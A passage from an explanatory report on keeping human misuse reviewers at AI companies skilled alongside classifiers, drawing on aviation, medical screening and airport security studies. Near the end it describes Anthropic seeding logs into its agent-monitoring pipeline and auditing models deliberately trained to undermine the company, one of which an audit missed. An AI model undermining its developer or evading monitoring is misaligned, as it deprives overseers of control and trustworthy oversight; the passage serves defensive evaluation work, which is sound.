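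The first three rows cover flying by hand, which the pilots mostly did well except in the busy moments after an abandoned landing. The other rows cover navigating without the flight computer, and only one pilot completed that test without a significant error.

The researchers also disabled the warning system and secretly made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator failed, 15 noticed a problem and nine worked out what it was. If investigators lose skills in a similar way, they might still recognise an alarming log at once but have more trouble working out what had happened.

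The experiment can't prove that automation caused these weaknesses, because the researchers had no earlier results for the same pilots and no comparison group who flew without it. They found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Paying attention to what the automation does may therefore help preserve the skill, although weaker pilots may also be more prone to distraction.

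### Endoscopists before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths in the bowel during examinations. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared the same doctors' examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on days without AI in the three months after.

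The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The main weakness is that AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*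 (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Other details make the result harder to interpret. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the rate before the software arrived. This could mean that the patients or the workload had changed, or that weaker unaided skills lowered the assisted results too. The biggest falls were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

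Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. The doctors may have got used to the software's help and searched less carefully without it, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest lower motivation and focus as causes. If a misuse reviewer became less careful in the same way, paying more attention might be enough, whereas a lost ability would require retraining.

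Later evidence from the same field points the other way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish result is therefore weak evidence that skill loss is inevitable, though it is still a good reason to test people without their tools.

### Programmers who learn with AI

People who investigate an AI agent's behaviour often have to read code that the agent wrote. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help makes it harder to learn this skill. In the study, 52 programmers did two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

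According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to deal with errors.

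Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write the code scored 39% on average, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their work scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors scored 65%, close to the average for programmers without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more able or curious ones may have used it differently from the rest.

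The experiment measured whether people acquired a skill, not whether they lost one. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the results can't show what happens over a year of work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional help from a simulated AI, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. This study also covers only short-term learning.

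### Seven years of automated accounting

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a much longer case at an accounting firm in northern Europe. In 2008 the firm began using software to calculate how much value clients' buildings, machines and other assets lost. The task was hard because the accounts and the tax forms followed different rules, and a mismatch could build up over years. The software handled it so reliably that the accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax agency.

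The firm had taken some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, and one employee attended outside courses and passed on the material. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled not paying attention during the internal training because the software already took care of everything.

In 2015 management replaced the software with a general accounting system that could not do this task. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that did not match. The accountants had left out an adjustment they hadn't known the old software made. The employee who kept up with the rules had already resigned, and the firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier. The accountants then studied the rules, worked through old cases and attended compulsory training. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

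Some of the accountants had lost a skill and others had never fully learned it. One had long experience with these assets, but two had joined around the time the software was introduced and knew mainly the standard cases. This difference did not show for seven years because, with the software, all of them could produce a correct report.

The researchers interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and relied partly on the interviewees' memories. The researchers had no test scores from before or after. The study is therefore better evidence of how a firm can overlook a loss of skill than of how often such losses happen or how large they are.

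An AI company could overlook its reviewers' loss of skill because a reviewer who agrees with a good classifier makes mostly correct decisions, whether or not the reviewer could have made them alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between using an ability and forming one, and argues that current records of AI use show the use of abilities much better than their formation. It also notes that the evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

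Nobody has published a measurement of skill decay among misuse investigators. To measure it, a company would have to test the same investigators without classifiers before automation and again a year or two later, on cases of equal difficulty. It would also need a comparison group of similar investigators who kept working without classifiers, since skills may change for other reasons.

### Where new investigators come from

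Automation may affect beginners more than experienced staff. Easy cases are useful for training because the right answer is clear, a supervisor can explain a mistake quickly, and a beginner learns what normal activity looks like by seeing many of them. When a classifier handles these cases, beginners get something like the leftover tasks Bainbridge described, which they are least prepared to handle.

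In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a classifier took 760 of the 800 easy ones. If four beginners had been sharing the easy cases, each would have had 200 before automation and ten afterwards. The company could give them some of the 160 remaining hard cases, but a beginner who gets one wrong may not understand why, and the mistake may do more damage than one on an easy case.

The company may not notice the shortage for years. Suppose it has 20 senior investigators, two of them leave each year, and a beginner needs three years of training to replace one. The company then stops hiring beginners because there is no easy work for them. For three years, people already in training fill the gaps and the senior team stays at 20. In the fourth year it falls to 18. Even if the company resumes hiring at once, the new recruits need three years of training, and if a tenth of the senior team keeps leaving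 each year, only about 13 seniors will be left by then.

Companies can also hire experienced people from the police, banks or other online platforms. This works as long as those employers keep training beginners, but they have the same incentive to automate easy cases. Outside recruits would know more about fraud or terrorism than about misbehaving AI agents, which few people have experience with.

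How serious this is depends on how investigators learn, and AI companies have published little about that. Losing the easy cases to classifiers may matter little if most investigators learn by working beside a senior colleague on real investigations. It would matter much more if most start as reviewers and are promoted after a few thousand cases.

### The case for fewer routine cases

Automation could make reviewers more skilled, because they learn almost nothing from the thousandth obvious spam message, and a filtered queue contains far more harmful cases. At five minutes a case, a reviewer gets through 480 cases in a 40-hour week. In the earlier example, about 72 of those would be harmful with the second-stage filter and only four or five without it, so the filter gives the reviewer roughly 16 times as much practice with harmful conversations.

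AI can also teach. A beginner could ask a model why a payment pattern suggests money laundering and get an answer without waiting for a senior colleague. The programmers who asked conceptual questions learned about as much as those without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao compared their online records, where nobody enforced a ban on AI, with their entry to supervised contests that banned it. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead of practicing. Yao points out that both groups can produce the same work with AI, so a manager who sees only that work can't tell them apart.

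Keeping every old skill would also be wasteful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people must give up obsolete skills to benefit from technology, and that maintaining them takes time away from more useful ones. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting firm's manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency. The software had saved the team work for seven years, and the crisis came only when management removed it, so the firm's experience doesn't show that automation was a mistake.

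These arguments are strong for routine sorting and for kinds of harm the classifier already recognises, but weaker for harm it misses, because the classifier had flagged all 72 harmful cases the reviewer saw that week. A reviewer could become very good at recognising those and still fail to recognise a new kind of scam. Even while the accounting firm still had its software, its accountants were legally responsible for figures they could not explain, much like a reviewer who approves a police report based on a summary they cannot check.

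### Skills needed when a classifier fails

Reviewers can't take over from a failed classifier the way a pilot can take over from a failed autopilot, because reading 10 million conversations at five minutes each would take one person about 400 years of full-time work. Instead, they need to notice the failure, find out what the classifier missed, deal with the most dangerous cases and help engineers repair the classifier.

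To notice a classifier's failures, investigators have to recognise harm in a conversation with no flag, score or highlighted passage. Without that skill, reading random samples of unflagged conversations is of little use. They also need to know the harm area well enough to see when a new problem doesn't fit the existing categories, as with the ChatGPT conversations that fed users' delusions before OpenAI was looking for them. Engineers can't build a good detector until someone has described what it should find.

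Investigators then have to work from the original evidence. They should be able to reconstruct an agent's actions from the full log, notice a permission that the summary left out, and consider more than one explanation. Someone also has to be able to link accounts by hand. This isn't necessary for every case, but if no one can do it, no one can check whether the grouping software has missed half of a fraud ring or included an innocent customer.

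Reviewers have to stay good at judging intent, because they may have no chance to relearn it when a case arrives. The accountants had about two years to recover their skills, while a reviewer reading an apparent plan for a shooting may have an hour. By contrast, a company can let people forget how to use an old search tool if they could relearn it in an afternoon from a written guide.

Not every investigator needs all of these abilities, but relying on one expert is risky. The accounting firm depended on a single employee for most of its knowledge of the rules, and that employee resigned soon after hearing that the software would be removed.

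## Keeping human investigators capable

A company can maintain these abilities in more than one person, but most ways to do this take time away from reviewing queued cases. The best trials of these methods come from airport security and breast screening, where researchers can find out whether a screener was right. Nobody has published a trial of them on misuse reviewers.

### Judging a case before seeing the score

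Having reviewers decide before they see the classifier's score is meant to reduce automation bias, because they cannot simply copy the score. Each reviewer would read the conversation and enter a provisional decision with a line of evidence. The reviewer would then see the score and the reasons for it, and could change the decision. If the company records both decisions, it can count how often reviewers abandon a correct one after seeing the score.

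Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two other ways of making people think. They asked 199 people, recruited online, to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

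| Condition | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Made to decide first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

When people were made to think, their success rate on questions where the AI was wrong more than tripled, but they still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their average over all questions hardly changed, so they probably did slightly worse where the AI was right. The three methods did not reliably differ, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait.

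People tended to perform best on cases the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. If a company lets reviewers vote on which screen design to use, they could therefore choose the one that leads them to copy the most AI errors. The method also takes time. In the earlier example, an extra minute on each of the 505 cases would add more than eight hours to the original 42.

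Even when the classifier's score is hidden, reviewers whose queue contains only flagged cases know before reading a case that the classifier flagged it. Mixing in some unflagged conversations would make a case's presence in the queue less informative.

### Two independent readers

A second reader can catch a hasty dismissal, a skimmed passage or a copied score, but is less useful if they have already seen the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined data on 1.1 million women in England. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and other staff settled disagreements. In about a third of cases, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

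When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending for the first time, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision made almost no difference. So second readers mostly copied decisions to call women back, and each time they did, the case bypassed the staff who would have settled a disagreement. With the decision hidden, the programme called back slightly fewer women (3.96% compared with 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. But first readers, who never had an earlier decision to copy, also called back fewer women in that group, so the screening centres probably differed in other ways.

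A Dutch study gives a better idea of the drawbacks of second readings. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations. The first readers found 616 cancers, and second readers who could not see the first readers' decisions found another 82. The second readers also added 530 false alarms, because the programme called back every woman whom either reader flagged. There were about six false alarms and 1,200 second readings for each extra cancer found.

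Having a third person settle disagreements reduces false alarms. If reviewers each get 10% of cases wrong and their mistakes are independent, two readers and an arbiter together get 2.8% wrong. In the queue of 505 cases, they would miss about two harmful cases and act against 12 harmless users, compared with eight and 43 for a single reviewer. They would also need about 1,100 readings instead of 505.

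Pooling independent opinions has worked elsewhere in medicine. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that combined diagnoses from as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual physicians' diagnoses. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found that combining radiologists' separate readings of mammograms caught more cancers than single readers. Pooling works less well when everyone tends to make the same error, as the students who sorted blood cells did when cancerous cells were rare.

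Few companies could afford two readers for every flag, but software could choose which flags get a second reader. Software did this for mammograms in the Swedish breast-screening trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. A misuse team could reserve second readings for proposed police reports, dismissed flags about violence, and a few cases chosen at random.

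### Seeded cases with prompt feedback

A *seeded case* is a case with a known answer that the company puts in the queue as if it were real. Seeding counters the prevalence effect by making harmful cases more common. It also lets reviewers learn about harm they missed, which they never learn from appeals. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the psychologist Donald Broadbent was already discussing the principle in 1964, for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

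Airports have the most experience with planting test cases among real ones. Their version, *threat image projection*, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that the screener then sees a message that the threat was projected, or a different message after missing it. After a hit, the screener checks the bag again without the added image, because the bag may also contain a real threat.

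A misuse team could do the same with edited versions of old cases. The team would tell each reviewer the correct answer as soon as they decide, and withdraw the case before anyone reports its fictional user to the police.

Scores on projected threats predict how people perform on real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But hit rates were lower in the covert tests, so a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded cases will probably catch less than 90% of real ones.

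It is less clear that seeding makes people better at detection. Hit rates at that airport rose over the four years, but the screeners may have become familiar with the images. In a more encouraging laboratory study from 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people from becoming too reluctant to report targets when targets later became rare and feedback stopped. A review team could copy this with a ten-minute practice set at the start of a shift.

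Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds instead of the harm. In airport baggage screening, about one projected image in six looks artificial, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search such images and calculated that without the badly aligned threats, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. That is a small distortion, but a text seed could be easier to spot than an X-ray one if it comes from an account with no history. Artificial-looking images were much rarer when the software put the threat in a packed bag (7%) than among loose items in a tray (45%), which suggests placing seeds in accounts with plenty of ordinary activity.

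The team needs harmless seeds too, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every harmful seed. In the checked-baggage system that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, half of the seeded images were harmless, and screeners' false-alarm rates on them varied widely.

### How many seeded cases are enough

If a reviewer's true hit rate is p and the company seeds n harmful cases, the measured rate will usually fall within this margin of the true one:

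margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

"Usually" here means 95% of the time. For a true hit rate of 80%:

| Harmful seeded cases | Margin | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 18 points | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | About 8 points | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 400 | About 4 points | 33 hours 20 minutes |

On 20 cases, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% could easily score 65% or 95%. A manager who rewarded the reviewer for scoring 95%, or sent them for retraining for scoring 65%, would be responding to chance. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

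Detecting a decline in the hit rate is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, a company needs about 290 harmful seeded cases before the fall and 290 after it. That is too many for one reviewer in a few months, but a team of ten needs only 29 per reviewer in each period, so the company can measure the team's hit rate much sooner than an individual's.

Airport data support a similar conclusion about ranking individuals. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threat images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they advise at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. More images were needed as they became too easy, and by the last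 half-year, when nearly everyone scored highly, reaching even 0.7 took 189. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

### Anthropic's test with five logs

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a seeding test of its own monitoring. It inserted five known logs from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage of its pipeline surfaced four. The measured rate is 80%, with an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99%. This result is consistent with a filter that loses most of the correct flags it receives or one that loses almost none.

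The test also measured only the automated filter. Anthropic reported which logs the second stage surfaced, but not how often its researchers recognise misbehaviour in what they read. To measure that, the company would have to leave seeded logs in the weekly reading until a researcher has judged them. Two seeded logs a week would add roughly 7% to the 30 or so summaries that reach a researcher by this route, and it would take about a year to get results for 100 of them.

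A company that inserts seeds at the start should record the stage at which each missed seed was lost. If the monitor catches 95% of harmful logs, the filter keeps 80% of those and the reader recognises 90% of the remainder, the whole system catches 68%. A perfect reader would raise that only to 76%, so effort would be better spent on the filter.

### Time at the screen

European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of reading X-ray images, to prevent the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance over time on a monitoring task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit did not come from research on baggage screening. They tested it for four months at an international airport, asking 22 screeners to work for up to an hour, with permission to stop when tired, while 19 others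 kept to the usual 20 minutes.

The first group stopped after 35 minutes on average. Their hit rate stayed level over time when the workload was low or average, and fell only when it was high and they sped up to cope. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. They also describe an earlier airport study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of projected threats at first, but 87% after half an hour.

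Experts who set their own pace may not need a limit on session length. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 mammogram readers in the English screening programme. They found no fall in cancer detection as readers went through 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women called back fell from 4.66% to 3.24% over the same stretch, mainly because readers raised fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the length of their own sessions.

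Misuse teams should be careful with that conclusion. As they went on, the readers seem to have required stronger signs of cancer before calling a woman back. This didn't reduce detection in England because they began by calling back many women with only slight signs. But in a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, detection dropped by about 5% over the first 100 cases. A reviewer who comes to require stronger evidence over an afternoon might miss a threat of violence.

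Overall, the trials support limiting how fast investigators work more than how long they work without a break. A ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of reading would take up a third of the team's reading time, while dropping a speed target for long logs might prevent more mistakes. However, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that breaks during a simulated hour of screening made the work less distressing, although they didn't change performance.

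### Working some cases without aids

Aviation regulators try to prevent skill decay by encouraging pilots to fly by hand. In a safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that constant use of automatic systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually at suitable times, such as when the workload is low. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines more guidance on procedures and training. The European regulator, EASA, also seeks a balance between automation and manual skill, but its recommendations are not mandatory.

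This is professional advice, and none of it is based on a trial that compared pilots with and without such practice. *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from the regional safety group RASG-PA, cites an airline industry survey of 5,650 respondents that concluded pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. Surveys like this record what people in the industry believe.

Investigators should practice the skills that fade. Werfelman (2015) reports that Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator showed a decline in thinking skills, such as tracking the aircraft's position, rather than in hand control. The equivalent practice for investigators is reconstructing an agent's actions from the raw log or linking accounts without the grouping software. Reading short flagged messages with the score hidden would exercise these skills much less.

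Unaided work lowers accuracy in the short term. The dermatology physicians were about 12 percentage points less accurate without the language model's answers. If the gap were similar in misuse review, working 50 live cases a week without aids would cause about six extra mistakes a week. A company can avoid them by following the pilots' low-workload rule and using closed cases, or by having a colleague with the full set of tools check each decision before anyone acts on it. Both options take extra staff time.

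Occasional practice may also be too little. The Polish endoscopists still worked some days without their AI software, and their results don't suggest that this protected their skill.

### Staged operations

In a staged operation, colleagues build a whole scheme for investigators to uncover, such as a fraud ring with several accounts and a website, or an AI model trained to misbehave. Investigators can then practice skills that a single seeded case doesn't exercise, including forming competing explanations and deciding when to alert someone senior.

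Anthropic has tested its alignment audits, the checks it runs on a model's behaviour, on deliberately misaligned models. In an early exercise, human investigators found one model's worrying behaviour and traced its cause. In another, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to undermine the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Including harmless models matters because investigators who expect a misaligned model in every exercise are likely to name one even when the evidence is weak.

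In the most recent exercise Anthropic described in April, the audit missed the misaligned model, although the company's monitoring detected its harmful behaviour. It is useful to discover such a failure in an exercise, but there have been too few exercises to estimate a success rate, and the company chose the kinds of misbehaviour it planted.

Covert tests at airports are a simpler version of a staged operation. The screeners who were tested receive the results and discuss them with the quality control team. Buser and colleagues argue that projected images cannot replace covert tests, because only covert tests cover bag searches and pat-downs. Similarly, a seeded conversation ends when the reviewer makes a decision, while a staged operation can continue through the investigation and the draft police report until someone reveals the exercise.

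A staged operation that occupies four investigators for two days takes 64 hours, enough for about 770 five-minute reviews, not counting the time to build it. A team might run two or three a year.

### Rotating people between the queue and investigations

Rotation addresses both skill decay and the shortage of future investigators. Reviewers who spend part of the year on investigations learn to link accounts and follow leads outside the company's data. Investigators who return to the review queue see ordinary material, which helps them notice odd patterns. Someone who has just exposed a fake think tank is more likely to recognise the next one from a single harmless-looking request.

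Airport screeners also rotate, usually every 20 minutes or so between four positions at the checkpoint. This rests their eyes but teaches them nothing about investigation. No trial has tested longer rotations in misuse work, so the case for them relies on what is known about practice.

Short rotations would break up investigations that last for months, while long ones would let investigators' skill at reviewing the queue fade. Handing over a half-finished case also loses whatever the first investigator noticed but didn't write down. Rotations of about three months, with two people on each major case who leave at different times, would limit these problems. Some work should stay with specialists, because three months is too short to learn how a foreign intelligence service operates.

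### Learning how cases ended

A reviewer who bans a user or closes a flag rarely learns what happened next. Later evidence could correct wrongful bans and wrongly closed flags, and it might come from an appeal, a second account, an investigation, a police reply or a victim's report.

Breast screening programmes collect such evidence routinely. The Dutch researchers gathered about two years of hospital reports on every woman the readers called back. They also traced 162 cancers that appeared between screenings. Every six weeks, a supervising radiologist in that region met the staff who take the mammograms to discuss all the decisions to call women back.

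Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 results and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, a moderate gain, but made it worse in over a third of cases. Feedback tended to help less when it drew attention to the person instead of the task. Telling an investigator that they read the summary but not message 31 is therefore likely to help more than ranking investigators against each other.

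Outcomes are also a biased sample, because appeals reveal only false alarms. A company can balance those false alarms with the misses it finds by planting test cases and having cases read a second time. Managers should still judge each decision by the evidence the reviewer had at the time.

Following up one case in ten from a queue of 505, at 15 minutes each, would take nearly 13 hours a week. The police often will not say how a referral ended, and keeping user records longer to match them with outcomes intrudes on privacy.

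### Disturbing material

Some reviewers spend their days reading about child abuse, suicide and planned killings. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators who said such work had damaged their mental health. Harm to reviewers is reason enough to act, and a team also loses skill when experienced staff burn out and leave.

Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed moderators about their work and health. Those who saw distressing content more often reported more psychological distress and more *secondary trauma* (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering). The link was weaker among those who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered. The moderators were surveyed only once, so healthier people may have viewed their colleagues more kindly. But support and feedback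 take few resources, and telling investigators how their cases ended could help maintain both their well-being and their skills.

Changing how the material looks has better experimental support. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested this in a live review operation (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, 2019). Showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact on reviewers, but completely blurring images made the job difficult.

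Reviewers at AI companies mostly read text, which can't be softened by greyscale as images can. Review software could instead collapse the most graphic passages and let the reviewer open only those needed for the decision. If three lines already prove that a user is sexualising a child, the reviewer can ban the account without reading the other 200. But when a user may be planning a shooting, the detail that makes the threat credible may be anywhere in the conversation, and collapsing text could hide it, just as a bad summary could.

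Single-session *debriefing*, in which people go over a traumatic event in detail soon afterwards, is a common measure with a poor record. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, reviewed the randomised trials and found that debriefing did not prevent the disorder. In one trial, people who had been debriefed were more likely to have it a year later. The trials covered victims of events such as accidents, not people who read about violence for a living, but they are still a reason to keep such sessions voluntary. They are not evidence against continuing access to a counsellor, which is a different service.

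The surest way to protect investigators is to reduce their exposure to graphic material. Hash-matching spares them from looking at known abuse images again, and rotation gives them weeks away from the worst queues. A company can also cap the hours each person spends on graphic material, though with a two-hour daily cap, four people have to share the work one used to do. Seeded cases should not add to the exposure, so most can be about fraud or hacking, and those about violence need not be graphic.

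### One team's week

These remedies all draw on the same limited investigator hours. Assigning two readers to every case would halve the number of cases a team can decide. Seeded cases take reading time without settling anything about a real user, and unaided work either lowers accuracy or requires a second check.

Combining some of these tasks saves time. If two reviewers read the same seeded cases, the company can learn whether their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer misses 10% of the harmful seeds and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 1%. If both miss 5% instead, a second reading is much less useful than it seems, and the company could give the second reader different evidence or drop some second readings. Reviewers can also practice unaided on closed cases with well-established answers, so that the practice also measures the skill it is meant to preserve.

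The table below assumes a hypothetical team of ten people who each work 40 hours. It also assumes ten minutes per case, because reviewers record a judgement before seeing the score and give a reason for every decision.

| Work | Hours | What the team gets done |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases, first reading | 130 | 780 cases |
| Independent second readings | 30 | 180 cases, mostly serious flags |
| Random samples | 40 | 240 cases, mostly flags that the filter discarded |
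| Seeded cases | 10 | 60 cases, half of them harmless |
| Unaided work | 20 | 60 closed cases at 20 minutes each, from the original logs |
| Open investigation | 100 | Two and a half full-time posts |
| Staged operations and feedback on old cases | 20 | Two hours per person |
| Breaks, meetings and counselling | 50 | An hour a day per person |

Five people could each investigate for two and a half days a week and swap with the other five every three months. That gives them long enough stretches to follow a lead and keeps everyone working on the queue for part of the week.

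Under this plan, the team decides 780 flagged cases a week. It could decide 2,100 if it spent all its time apart from breaks and meetings on first readings. Whether the plan is worthwhile depends on the other 1,320 cases. If they are mostly low-ranked spam, the team loses little by leaving them to software. If they include credible threats, the company needs more reviewers, and until it has them the team should move hours from investigation and unaided work to first readings. It should also set a date for restoring those hours, because a backlog is visible every morning but lost skills can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did for seven years at the accounting firm.

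With 30 harmful seeds a week, the team would review 100 in a little over three weeks, enough to estimate its overall hit rate to within about 8 points. Each reviewer would see only three a week and would need about eight months to reach 100. Managers could therefore use the team's monthly hit rate to adjust the plan, for example by moving hours from first to second readings when it falls, long before they could fairly judge any one reviewer by their own rate.
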